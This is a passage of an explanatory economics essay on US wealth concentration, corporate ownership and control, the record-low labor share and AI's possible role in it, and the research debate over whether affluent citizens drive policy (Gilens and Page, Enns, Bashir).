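Future Social Security benefits clearly belong in a comparison of wealth when the question is how securely people live. But they add nothing to the resources a household can put into politics, because nobody can sell them, borrow against them, leave them to a child or give them to a campaign. Congress can also cut them, and the Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right in them. For many Americans, these benefits are worth more than anything they own, and voters have to keep defending them.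 These Americans therefore depend more on democratic control than the rich do.

### The global picture

The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds far greater extremes worldwide. The richest 0.001 percent, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorer half of humanity. They average almost €1 billion each, compared with about €6,500 for a person in the bottom half, according to Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). In almost every region the top 1 percent hold more than the bottom 90 percent, so the American pattern is not unusual.

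These figures are rougher than the American ones. The World Inequality Lab acknowledges that many governments publish no reliable data on income and wealth, and that some of the largest economies withhold their tax statistics. Saez and Zucman also help direct the database behind the report, so it leans toward their side of the dispute over tax returns. Still, no plausible correction would close a gap of this size. The gap's political meaning is less clear, because citizens vote in countries and no government is accountable to the world's poorer half. National distributions are therefore better evidence of whether a given democracy is at risk.

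### Are corporations richer than ordinary people?

People own companies, so a company's value is already part of its shareholders' wealth. People who worry about corporate power often say that corporations now have more wealth than ordinary people, which treats the two as rival owners. Suppose a village has one mill, worth $1 million, and its residents own all the shares as well as $1 million of houses. The residents have $2 million in total, and listing the mill's $1 million separately would count it twice.

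The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* list who held corporate shares in the second quarter of 2026.

| Holder | Shares held | Percent of total |
|---|---|---|
| Households and nonprofits, directly | $52.1 trillion | 42% |
| Foreign investors in US shares | $22.2 trillion | 18% |
| Mutual funds | $18.6 trillion | 15% |
| Exchange-traded funds | $12.8 trillion | 10% |
| Pension funds | $10.2 trillion | 8% |
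| Nonfinancial companies | $3.9 trillion | 3% |
| Insurers, hedge funds, governments and others | $3.9 trillion | 3% |
| Total | $123.7 trillion | |

The total overstates the value of American companies. It includes $14.4 trillion of foreign shares that Americans own and about $16.5 trillion of shares in exchange-traded funds and similar vehicles, which are pools of stocks that trade like a single stock. The fund holdings are counted twice, because a household's share in a fund appears in the first row and the stocks that the fund owns appear further down. Subtracting both amounts leaves about $93 trillion as the value of American companies.

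About $12 trillion of that sum is in S corporations, which have at most 100 shareholders, who pay the tax on the company's profits themselves. Some S corporations are very large, but many are local firms such as dental practices and building contractors.

Households and nonprofits held $74.0 trillion of shares, including those held through mutual funds, retirement accounts and life insurance, according to the Federal Reserve. This is roughly 70 percent of all the shares in the Federal Reserve's table, excluding shares in the funds themselves. Most corporate wealth is already part of household wealth, so comparing the two totals to see which is larger makes no sense.

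American companies are worth $93 trillion, about 22 times the net worth of the bottom half of households and 1.6 times that of the bottom 90 percent. If the bottom half sold everything it had, it could not buy a twentieth of American business. The totals being compared partly overlap, because the bottom 90 percent own some of the shares in these companies.

The top 1 percent of American households own about 51 percent of the stocks and mutual funds held by households outside retirement plans, and the top 0.1 percent alone own about a quarter. The bottom half held 1.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Most of the rest belongs to the households just below the top 1 percent. If AI raised the total value of these holdings by $100, and everyone's holdings rose in proportion, about $51 would go to the top 1 percent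 and about $1 to the bottom half.

The current distribution of ownership is therefore a partial answer to Boix's question of how many people would own capital in an automated economy. If income shifted from wages to profits, a possibility the next section examines, the gains would go mostly to people who are already rich unless ownership also changed. Retirement accounts would spread the gains somewhat more widely, because the rest of the top 1 percent and the households below them hold far more in such accounts than the very richest do.

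Direct stock ownership has become less common. Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* that fewer than one family in five owned individual stocks in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000. Yet stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Many middle-class savers thus have some stake in high profits, though usually a much larger one in their wages.

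### Market value and GDP

Another popular comparison, between a company's market value and a country's gross domestic product (GDP), mixes a stock with a flow. Market value, like wealth, is measured at one moment, while GDP, like income, is measured over a period. It is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Saying that a company worth $4 trillion is as large as a country with a GDP of $4 trillion is like saying that a person with a $500,000 house is five times as rich as a neighbor with a $100,000 salary.

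Investors who buy a share pay now for profits they expect over many years, so a company's market value is normally many times its annual profit. A hypothetical company worth $4 trillion might earn $100 billion a year and pay $60 billion in wages. Leaving aside taxes and wear on equipment, it would contribute roughly the sum of the two, $160 billion, to GDP. That is about 0.5 percent of US GDP, which is about $32 trillion, although the company's market value equals an eighth of GDP. Dividing market value by GDP is therefore a faulty way to measure a company's share of the economy. By that method, American companies together would be almost three times as large as the whole US economy.

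Market value can reasonably be compared with other wealth. The same company would be worth nearly as much as the combined net worth of the bottom half of American households. Its annual output is a better guide than its market value to how much a country depends on it, and so to its structural power. A highly valued company with few workers and little domestic production may have less power over a government than a less valuable one that employs much of a region's workforce.

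### Owning a company and controlling it

The figures so far show who receives the gains from corporations. Political power also depends on who decides what corporations do, and these may be different people. For example, Standard Oil's trustees voted other people's shares as well as their own.

Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that the owners of much of American business no longer controlled it. They studied the 200 largest nonbanking companies, which held nearly half of all nonbanking corporate wealth. In 44 percent of these companies, with 58 percent of the group's wealth, stock was spread among so many shareholders that none could direct the business. Managers who owned little stock ran these companies and in practice chose their successors.

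Large shareholders could still defeat managers in a fight for control. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. forced out the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, one of the companies created by the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, while holding only about 15 percent of the shares. Persuading other shareholders took an expensive campaign that few owners could have afforded. Scattered ownership was much less common outside the United States and Britain. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, 1999) found that families or governments controlled most large companies elsewhere.

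Index funds have since given a few fund managers many of the votes that were once scattered among shareholders. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 large companies in the S&P 500, and charges savers very little because nobody has to pick stocks. A nurse with $10,000 in such a fund gets the dividends and price gains, but the fund's manager normally casts the votes at shareholder meetings. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) estimated that the three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about 25 percent of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and that their share could reach 40 percent within two decades.

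This concentration of votes does not give the three firms control of American business. They owe legal duties to their savers, and because they compete on low fees, they have little reason to spend money on supervising companies. Bebchuk and Hirst expect them to defer too much to corporate managers. BlackRock began letting some large clients direct their own votes in 2022, and other asset managers have tried similar schemes. But small savers have little reason to study hundreds of ballots, so in practice corporate managers often remain in charge, much as Berle and Means described.

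The spread of retirement accounts and index funds has increased democratic control of corporations less than the ownership figures suggest. A worker whose pension includes shares in an oil company has no real say over the company's lobbying, just as life insurance customers in 1904 had no real say over their insurers' gifts to the Republican Party. At companies with a dominant founder, including some of the leading AI companies, ownership and control are once again combined, and special classes of stock can give the founder a far larger share of the votes than of the money invested.

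## The fall in workers' share of American income

Step 2 of the argument, that income is moving from workers to owners, is easier to check than most claims about inequality. Two sets of official American statistics track workers' share of income every quarter, and both show it at a record low. Economists disagree about how much of the fall is real, what caused it, and whether AI has contributed much so far.

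### The two official measures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the labor share for nonfarm businesses by dividing the labor compensation they pay by their output in current dollars, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). The share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It fell to 52.7 percent the next quarter, according to the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

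| Period | Labor share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 (the highest) | 66.2% |
| Average for the 1980s | 62.4% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Average since the start of 2020 | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The 1960 figure comes from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The two averages come from Scheid (2026), and the 2000 figure comes from Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

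Almost all of the fall came after 2000. Phillips reports that the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so about 7 of the 11 points had been lost by then. Measuring from early 2000 makes the fall look larger, because the stock market was booming and the money employees made by cashing in stock options counted as pay. Measured from the 1980s average, the fall is just under 10 points.

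Small changes from one quarter to the next mean little, because the BLS revises its figures. In June 2026 Scheid gave the latest share as 54.1 percent, and by August the BLS had lowered its first-quarter figure to 53.7 percent.

The Commerce Department's figures give a lower share. Employees' wages and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half. Gross domestic income is all the income earned in production. In theory it equals GDP, but the two are calculated from different data and never quite match. The Commerce Department's statisticians consider GDP more reliable, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic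 Income*.

The two measures differ mainly in what they cover. The BLS counts only the business sector and credits the self-employed with wages, as WSWS (2026), a socialist news site, explains. The Commerce measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay. Its total income includes the output of government and nonprofits, which goes mostly to wages, and the rent that homeowners are assumed to pay themselves, none of which goes to wages. A simplified economy with $100 of income shows how both figures can be right.

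| Part of the economy | Output | Employees' pay | Wages credited to the self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | $75 | $36 | $4 |
| Government and nonprofits | $15 | $13 | $0 |
| Owner-occupied homes | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $100 | $49 | $4 |

Of every $100 of GDP, about $75 comes from the business sector that the BLS measures. Workers get $40 of that $75, or 53 percent, by the BLS method. The Commerce method uses the full $100, of which employees get $49, or 49 percent. News reports often mistakenly describe the BLS figure as a share of GDP.

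### What the fall means for pay

If workers' share had stayed at 63.9 percent, its level in early 2000, instead of falling to 52.8 percent, and businesses had produced the same amount, pay would be about 21 percent higher. A job that costs an employer $50 an hour in wages and benefits would cost about $60.50.

Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* makes a similar calculation with the Commerce measure, which fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025. At the 1980 share, workers would have received an extra $2 trillion a year, or $12,000 per employed American. At the 49.6 percent reported a year later, the gap is closer to $2.8 trillion, or nearly $17,000 each.

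These calculations assume that output would have been the same whatever happened to the labor share, which may be wrong. If the share fell because companies bought machines that made the economy more productive, without those machines, workers would have had a larger share of a smaller total. If output today would be about 17 percent lower without the changes that reduced the labor share, workers have broken even in absolute terms.

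Pay has grown, but more slowly than output. Median household income rose 39 percent after inflation between 1984 and 2024, according to Axios. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4 percent while hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. Workers have therefore lost relative power while growing somewhat richer.

Much of the difference went to profits. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, calculates that corporate profits after tax rose from 5.8 percent of GDP in 2000 to 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The increase is worth $2.1 trillion a year, or $15,400 per household. Part of it came at the government's expense rather than workers', because Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent in 2017. Most households received much less than $15,400 because stock ownership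 is so concentrated.

### Possible causes

Of the explanations for the fall, automation matters most for the argument about AI. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. If a product takes ten equally costly tasks and people do six of them, the labor share is 60 percent. When a machine takes over one of the six, the share falls to 50 percent, even if the company then sells more and hires extra people for the other five. New tasks that only people can do, such as programming the machines, push the share back up.

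In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation reduced the demand for labor by about 0.5 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks restored almost all of it. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced demand by 0.7 percent a year and new tasks restored only half of that. But they inferred these numbers largely from changes in each industry's labor share, so some of what they attributed to automation may have other causes, such as higher profit margins. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they counted actual machines and found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowers wages by about 0.4 percent. Since American industry added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, robots alone cannot explain much of the fall in workers' share of income.

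Cheaper machines could also lower the labor share, but only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated it at about 1.25 in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), and concluded that falling equipment prices explained roughly half of a worldwide decline. Most other estimates are below 1, which would imply that cheaper machines raise the labor share.

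David Autor and four colleagues offer a different explanation in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). Some very productive companies need few workers for each dollar of sales, and these companies have been taking business from the rest. Suppose two retailers each add $100 of value, and one pays out $70 in wages and the other $40. Their combined labor share is 55 percent. If half of the first retailer's business moves to the second, wages fall to $95 out of $200, and the combined share drops to 47.5 percent, although each company still pays out the same share of its value in wages. Using census data from 1982 to 2012, Autor and colleagues found that most of the fall in the labor share came from such shifts between companies. The fall was largest in the industries where a few companies had gained the most market share.

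Large companies may also have gained the power to charge more. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), by Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, estimates markups, the percentage by which a company's prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. The average markup for publicly traded American companies rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Nearly all of the increase came from companies whose markups were already high, while the typical company's markup barely changed.

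This estimate implies a larger fall in the labor share than has occurred. If an item costs $100 to make and $60 of that is wages, raising its price from $121 to $161 cuts wages from about 50 to 37 percent of the price, a fall of about a quarter. The labor share of the whole economy has fallen by much less. De Loecker and colleagues answer part of this objection by pointing out that overhead costs also rose, so profits grew less than markups. Critics such as James Traina say that marketing and management should count as costs of production, and that most of the increase in markups disappears when they are included.

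Weaker unions are a plausible cause because they change how a company divides its revenue even if its technology and prices stay the same. About a third of American workers belonged to unions in the 1950s, compared with about 6 percent of private-sector workers today. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers estimated that the premium workers at large corporations earned over similar workers elsewhere fell from 12 percent of the corporations' net output in the early 1980s to 6 percent in the 2010s. They also argue that rising monopoly power would have led companies to invest less and hire fewer people, whereas weak unions can explain high profits alongside low unemployment.

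However, the decline of unions does not closely match the timing of the fall in the labor share. Unions had been shrinking for decades before 2000, while the labor share stayed above 60 percent for most of that time. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin also found little evidence that the share fell most in the industries where unions declined most.

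Their preferred explanation was trade, with companies moving the most labor-intensive work abroad and keeping work in the United States that used more machinery and fewer people. The payroll share of income fell more in industries that faced more competition from imports, and this pattern could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which the overall share fell over about 25 years. The timing fits, since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and American factory employment collapsed soon afterwards. But Autor and colleagues found that the share also fell in retailing and wholesaling, which imports cannot easily replace.

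Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield reviewed this research in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022) and found that the published estimates add up to many times the actual fall. One reason is that most studies compare industries or regions. A study can show that places with more robots did worse than places with fewer, but not how robots affected the whole country, because workers and spending move between places. The causes also overlap. For example, a retailer that automates its warehouses, imports more of its goods and keeps unions out may become a superstar firm and raise its prices.

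The politics of step 2 depends on which causes mattered most. Congress could change the law on unions or mergers, so a fall due to weak unions or market power is partly a result of policy. A fall due to automation would be harder to reverse by law and more likely to continue as AI improves.

### Disputes about measurement

Some economists think the official figures overstate the fall. The BLS has to guess how much of a self-employed person's income is payment for work, and its traditional method assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly wage as employees. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin calculated that this assumption produced about a third of the fall in the published share up to the early 2010s.

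Tax planning creates a similar problem inside companies. A surgeon who owns a practice organized as an S corporation might take $200,000 as salary and $600,000 as profit because profit is taxed more lightly, even though nearly all of the money pays for the surgeon's own work. In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022), Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated that labeling pay as profit in this way explains about a third of the fall in the corporate sector's labor share since 1978.

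When rents rise, the Commerce measure includes more capital income for homeowners, even though no employer has gained at a worker's expense. Matthew Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, found that housing accounted for all of the long-run rise in capital's share across the large rich economies. But the BLS measure leaves out owner-occupied homes and has still fallen steeply, so housing cannot be the main explanation for the fall in workers' share in the United States since 2000.

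Rognlie also subtracted depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it wears out, because nobody can spend that money. Suppose output is $100, pay is $60 and depreciation is $10. Workers get 60 percent of gross output and 67 percent of net output, the $90 left after depreciation. If pay then falls to $55 and depreciation rises to $15, the gross share drops by 5 percentage points but the net share drops by only about 2. Software and computer chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings, so the official figures may increasingly overstate owners' gains. The asset manager PIMCO nevertheless reports in *AI Market Power and Diminishing Labor Share* that net measures also show a decline.

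A more radical objection is that the whole long-run decline comes from a change in how American statisticians account for intangible capital, such as software, patents and research. They once treated a company's spending on these as an ordinary expense. They now count it as investment, which adds to output and to capital income but not to wages. According to *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), by Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng, the labor share would have had no downward trend under the old rules.

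That finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the new rules count a real gain for owners that the old rules left out. A company that spends $10 million writing software owns something valuable at the end, and the later profits go to its shareholders, not to the programmers. The new rules therefore seem the better guide to who has the means to influence politics.

Other measurement errors understate the fall. Labor income includes the pay of chief executives and the stock awards of senior engineers, so ordinary workers' share has fallen further than labor's total share.

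Researchers also disagree about whether workers' share of income has fallen in other countries. Karabarbounis and Neiman found declines in most of the countries they studied, and PIMCO describes the trend as global. But countries' statistics treat housing and the self-employed differently. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton adjusted for these differences in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020) and found that the share had fallen sharply in the United States but stayed fairly steady in most other advanced economies. German and French companies could buy the same robots and software as American ones. If Gutiérrez and Piton are right, technology alone did not cause the American fall, and institutions such as unions and competition law probably made a difference.

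### How much is due to AI so far

AI can explain only a small part of the fall in workers' share of income since 2000, because most of it happened before capable AI systems existed. The share has averaged 55.5 percent since the start of 2020 and is now 52.7 percent. Even if AI caused that entire difference, it would account for about 3 of the 11 percentage points lost since 2000.

Inflation probably caused some of the fall in workers' share of income. The labor share falls whenever prices and output per hour together grow faster than hourly pay, and in the second quarter of 2026 most of that growth was in prices. Bureau of Economic Analysis figures show the economy growing at an annual rate of 8.0 percent in dollars but only 1.5 percent after inflation, so prices rose by more than 6 percent, while pay rose 2.6 percent. Oil accounted for a large part of this inflation, and Baker finds that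 fossil fuel industry profits were up 590 percent on 2019. If pay later catches up with prices, some of the fall will reverse.

Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, does not credit AI with the recent productivity gains either. He tells Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that the gains largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation and capital spending, and from companies that hired too many people after the pandemic and then held back on hiring. In his view, AI has so far brought more concentration, as a few large companies capture the early profits. The same happened with the internet in the 1990s, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Daco sees no guarantee that this will happen again, and no reason why the labor share should stop falling at 50 percent.

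Productivity has picked up since Daco spoke. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Companies produced more with no increase in hours worked, as they would if AI were automating work. But one quarter is weak evidence, and growth over the full year was 2.4 percent, close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

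Surveys of employers have found little effect from AI. In *Russell's Teapot*, Servaas Storm, an economist very critical of the AI industry, cites a 2026 survey of 6,000 firms in four countries. About 80 percent of those using generative AI reported no measurable effect on jobs or productivity over the past three years. For much of that time, AI systems could do far less than they can now. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) also points out that new technology can lower measured productivity at first, because companies pay to reorganize before they see any benefit. The survey is therefore better evidence about the past than about the next few years.

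In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Paul Krugman (October 2026) describes a way for AI to hurt workers without replacing any of them. Most Americans who want a job have one, so the economy has little spare capacity. He argues that when technology companies borrow enormous sums for data centers in these conditions, they drive up interest rates. Builders of houses, offices and factories then cut back, while AI companies keep investing because interest matters less for chips that will be obsolete in a few years. Since the beginning of 2023, investment in technology has risen as a share of GDP and other investment has fallen. This did not happen in the 1990s, when money from abroad paid for much of the technology boom.

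The effect on workers comes from how few people a data center employs. In Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A large data center for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running.
2. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets.
3. The same $8.2 billion invested elsewhere would therefore support more than 10,000 jobs, about a hundred times as many.
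4. The largest technology companies may spend more than $10 trillion on data centers through 2032, which would leave that capital employing roughly ten million fewer people.

Krugman expects that ten million displaced workers would find other jobs, but that lower demand for labor would reduce wages and strengthen owners' position. In June, Krugman doubted that AI would do workers much harm, but changed position partly because of the scale of the spending.

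The ten million figure is rough and may well be too high. It assumes that AI displaces an average mix of investment, but if AI mostly displaces housing, the loss is smaller, because a finished house provides almost no jobs. Chips also wear out quickly, so $10 trillion spent over several years will never amount to $10 trillion of working equipment. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that companies create by using AI to expand. On the other hand, much of the money does not pay American workers to make the equipment. Net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, Roytburg reports.

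Daco and Krugman can both be right, since Daco explains where past productivity gains came from and Krugman describes how the investment boom affects demand for workers. The crowding out could lower wages even if AI turned out to be useless. It should also fade if the boom ends, whereas workers replaced by AI would not get their jobs back.

There is still limited evidence that AI is replacing workers. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2026 that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" of workers, though there were signs that it was taking work from younger and less experienced people in some sectors. Barr thinks the effect on workers' share of income will depend heavily on competition between AI companies. If they keep undercutting each other's prices, AI could become as cheap and common as internet access, and small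 businesses and their workers would share the gains. But if a handful of companies win, most of the gains will go to those companies' owners.

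## What studies find about wealth and political influence

A shift of income toward owners weakens democratic control only if owners can turn money into political power, which is step 3 of the argument. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), the best-known test of that step, concluded that economic elites and organized business groups have substantial independent influence on US government policy, while average citizens have little or none. Gilens and Page did not call the United States an oligarchy, although headlines about the study did. Political scientists have argued about the study ever since, and one of the most serious criticisms appeared only in May 2026.

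### How Gilens and Page measured influence

Gilens and his assistants collected questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favored a particular change in federal policy. For each of the 1,779 usable cases, they checked whether the government made the change within four years of the survey.

The surveys grouped incomes in different ways, so for each question Gilens estimated a curve relating people's income to their chance of favoring the proposal, which gave him the level of support at any income percentile. Gilens and Page used support at the 50th percentile as the view of the average citizen and support at the 90th, where a household earns more than nine-tenths of the others, as the view of economic elites. They also recorded where 43 powerful interest groups and industries stood on each proposal, and scored the balance between supporters and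 opponents.

They then ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor predicts an outcome when the others stay the same. Larger coefficients mean stronger effects.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

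Taken alone, the views of average citizens predict policy quite well, but their effect almost disappears once a regression also includes the views of the affluent and of interest groups. If those other groups are neutral, a proposal has about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens support it. But its chance rises from 18 to 45 percent as support among the affluent goes from one in five to four in five.

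Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because they and the affluent usually agreed. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". They also found that policy of any kind was hard to change. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time.

Business groups had nearly twice as much effect on policy as mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because there were more of them on each issue. The positions of business groups had almost no correlation with the views of affluent individuals. The affluent tended to want less government spending on nearly everything, while drug companies lobbied for health spending and arms makers for weapons spending. Corporations and well-off people may therefore push for different policies.

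All three factors together explained only 7.4 percent of the variation in whether proposals became policy. Gilens and Page attribute this partly to imperfect measures and acknowledge that they may have missed other important causes. A low figure is common when the outcome is yes or no, and a rise from 18 to 45 percent is still large. But it is hard to say that any group dominates the process when more than nine-tenths of the variation is unexplained.

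### Why the 90th percentile is a poor stand-in for billionaires

The "economic elites" in the study were not especially rich. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026), the political scientist Peter Enns puts the 2022 figure at just over $155,000, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. He adds that some political networks of very rich donors expect members to give more than that every year.

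Gilens and Page defend their use of affluent people's views as a measure of elite opinion with a 2011 survey that included 13 policy questions. The views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent, but only at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of views rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relationship.) Gilens and Page reason that if even a rough measure of elite opinion predicts policy, the truly wealthy probably have more influence than the study's estimates show.

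That reasoning works only if billionaires want roughly what schoolteachers want, but more strongly. The top 2 percent is nearly three million households, so its average is weak evidence of what the few hundred richest want. If billionaires want something else, the study could miss their influence entirely or attribute it to other people. The data also end in 2002, years before super PACs allowed individuals to put unlimited sums into federal campaigns. The study is therefore evidence about the upper middle class, while fears about AI concern a much smaller group.

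### Can the statistics separate the middle from the affluent?

When two groups nearly always agree, it is hard to tell which one the government is responding to. In the raw data, the correlation between the preferences of middle-income and affluent respondents was 0.94. An ordinary regression gave implausible results, which Gilens and Page attributed to survey errors shared by both groups. A slanted question, for instance, can push both groups' answers the same way and make their views look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page estimated the size of this error by comparing similar questions asked in the same year, and removing it lowered the correlation to 0.78.

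*Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) tested the method on artificial data. Bashir set the true coefficient for average citizens at about 0.4, more than half that for the affluent, and ran the same kind of regression. In over 20 percent of trials, the estimated effect of average citizens was essentially zero.

Gilens replied in 2016 that the simulation was flawed. Bashir had kept only the 5 percent or so of artificial datasets that resembled the real data in certain ways, and the effect of average citizens happened to be weak in those datasets. Converting the simulated outcomes to yes or no had also shrunk the effect. When Gilens removed both steps, fewer than 1 percent of trials gave a result near zero. He correctly pointed out that a high correlation makes estimates less precise but does not make them consistently too high or too low.

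Gilens made the stronger case in that exchange, but the correction for survey error remains a weak point. Enns found that the results depend heavily on how much shared error one assumes, and thinks Gilens and Page almost certainly assumed too much. If middle-income and affluent people really do agree, removing some of their agreement as error makes their views look more different than they are.

### Who wins when the two groups disagree

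A simpler approach is to count how often each group got its way when the two disagreed. Bashir found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people took opposite sides on only 185 of the proposals. The middle-income majority got the outcome it wanted 47 percent of the time, and the affluent majority 53 percent. With so few cases, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien looked more closely at these disputes. A conference version of the paper reports that the rich won slightly more often than the middle, with very little sign that they won mainly on tax cuts and other conservative economic policies. The poor did somewhat worse than everyone else. Most of the inequality came from the middle and the rich together blocking policies that the poor wanted, which the researchers call negative power.

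However, counting wins can hide unequal influence, because a group that opposes a change wins whenever the change doesn't happen. Suppose affluent and middle-income people disagree about 100 proposed changes. The affluent want 60 of them and get 24, while the middle-income group wants the other 40 and gets 10. The middle-income group has won 46 of the 100 disputes, because it also blocked 36 changes. Yet it got only 25 percent of the changes it wanted, compared with 40 percent for the affluent. In the real data, too, middle-income people were more likely than the affluent to prefer the status quo when the groups disagreed.

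Enns thinks less is at stake between middle-income and affluent people than the dispute suggests. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015), he calculated that the two groups' support differed by 10 percentage points or less on 82 percent of policies. Even on the rest, they tended to rank policies in the same order. For example, 72 percent of middle-income people might want more school funding and 52 percent a higher minimum wage, while the figures among the affluent are 60 and 40 percent. A politician who followed either group would give priority to schools.

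Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that getting what you want is different from having influence. He also found that affluent people were twice as likely as middle-income people to see policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison covered only 5 percent of the data, and that giving middle-income people the same success rate would have changed about 20 policies in more than two decades.

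A simple count treats every policy as equally important, but twenty policies could still matter a great deal if they included the minimum wage or the tax code. And if less wealthy people get the policies they want only because the rich want them too, that lasts only while the two groups agree. A large shift of income from wages to profits would give them more to disagree about.

Party makes a larger difference than income in this research. Between 1999 and 2002, strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by more than 10 points on 72 percent of policies, while middle-income and affluent people differed by that much on 18 percent. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) examined 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and found that senators mostly sided with their party's voters, whatever those voters' incomes. It concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence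 of the affluent and paid too little attention to partisan bias.

### The 2026 criticism

Before working with Page, Gilens had tried to get around the problem of agreement between the poor (at the 10th income percentile) and the affluent by studying only policies on which their support differed by more than 10 points. Support among the affluent predicted whether these policies were adopted, but support among the poor did not. Enns argued in 2026 that restricting the policies this way caused Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears when the groups are combined. Four equal-sized sets of hypothetical policies illustrate the problem.

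| Who likes the policies more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Adoption rises with support among the poor both for policies the affluent like more, from 40 to 55 percent, and for policies the poor like more, from 25 to 40 percent. But across all four rows, average adoption is 40 percent whether 20, 50 or 80 percent of the poor support a policy, so the poor seem to have no influence.

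Gilens's data follow a similar pattern. In his original analysis of 723 policies, the coefficient was 0.02 for the preferences of the poor and 0.46 for those of the affluent. When Enns accounted for the higher adoption rate of policies that the affluent liked more, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He also applied Gilens's method to artificial data in which both groups had equal influence, and got the false result that only the affluent had any.

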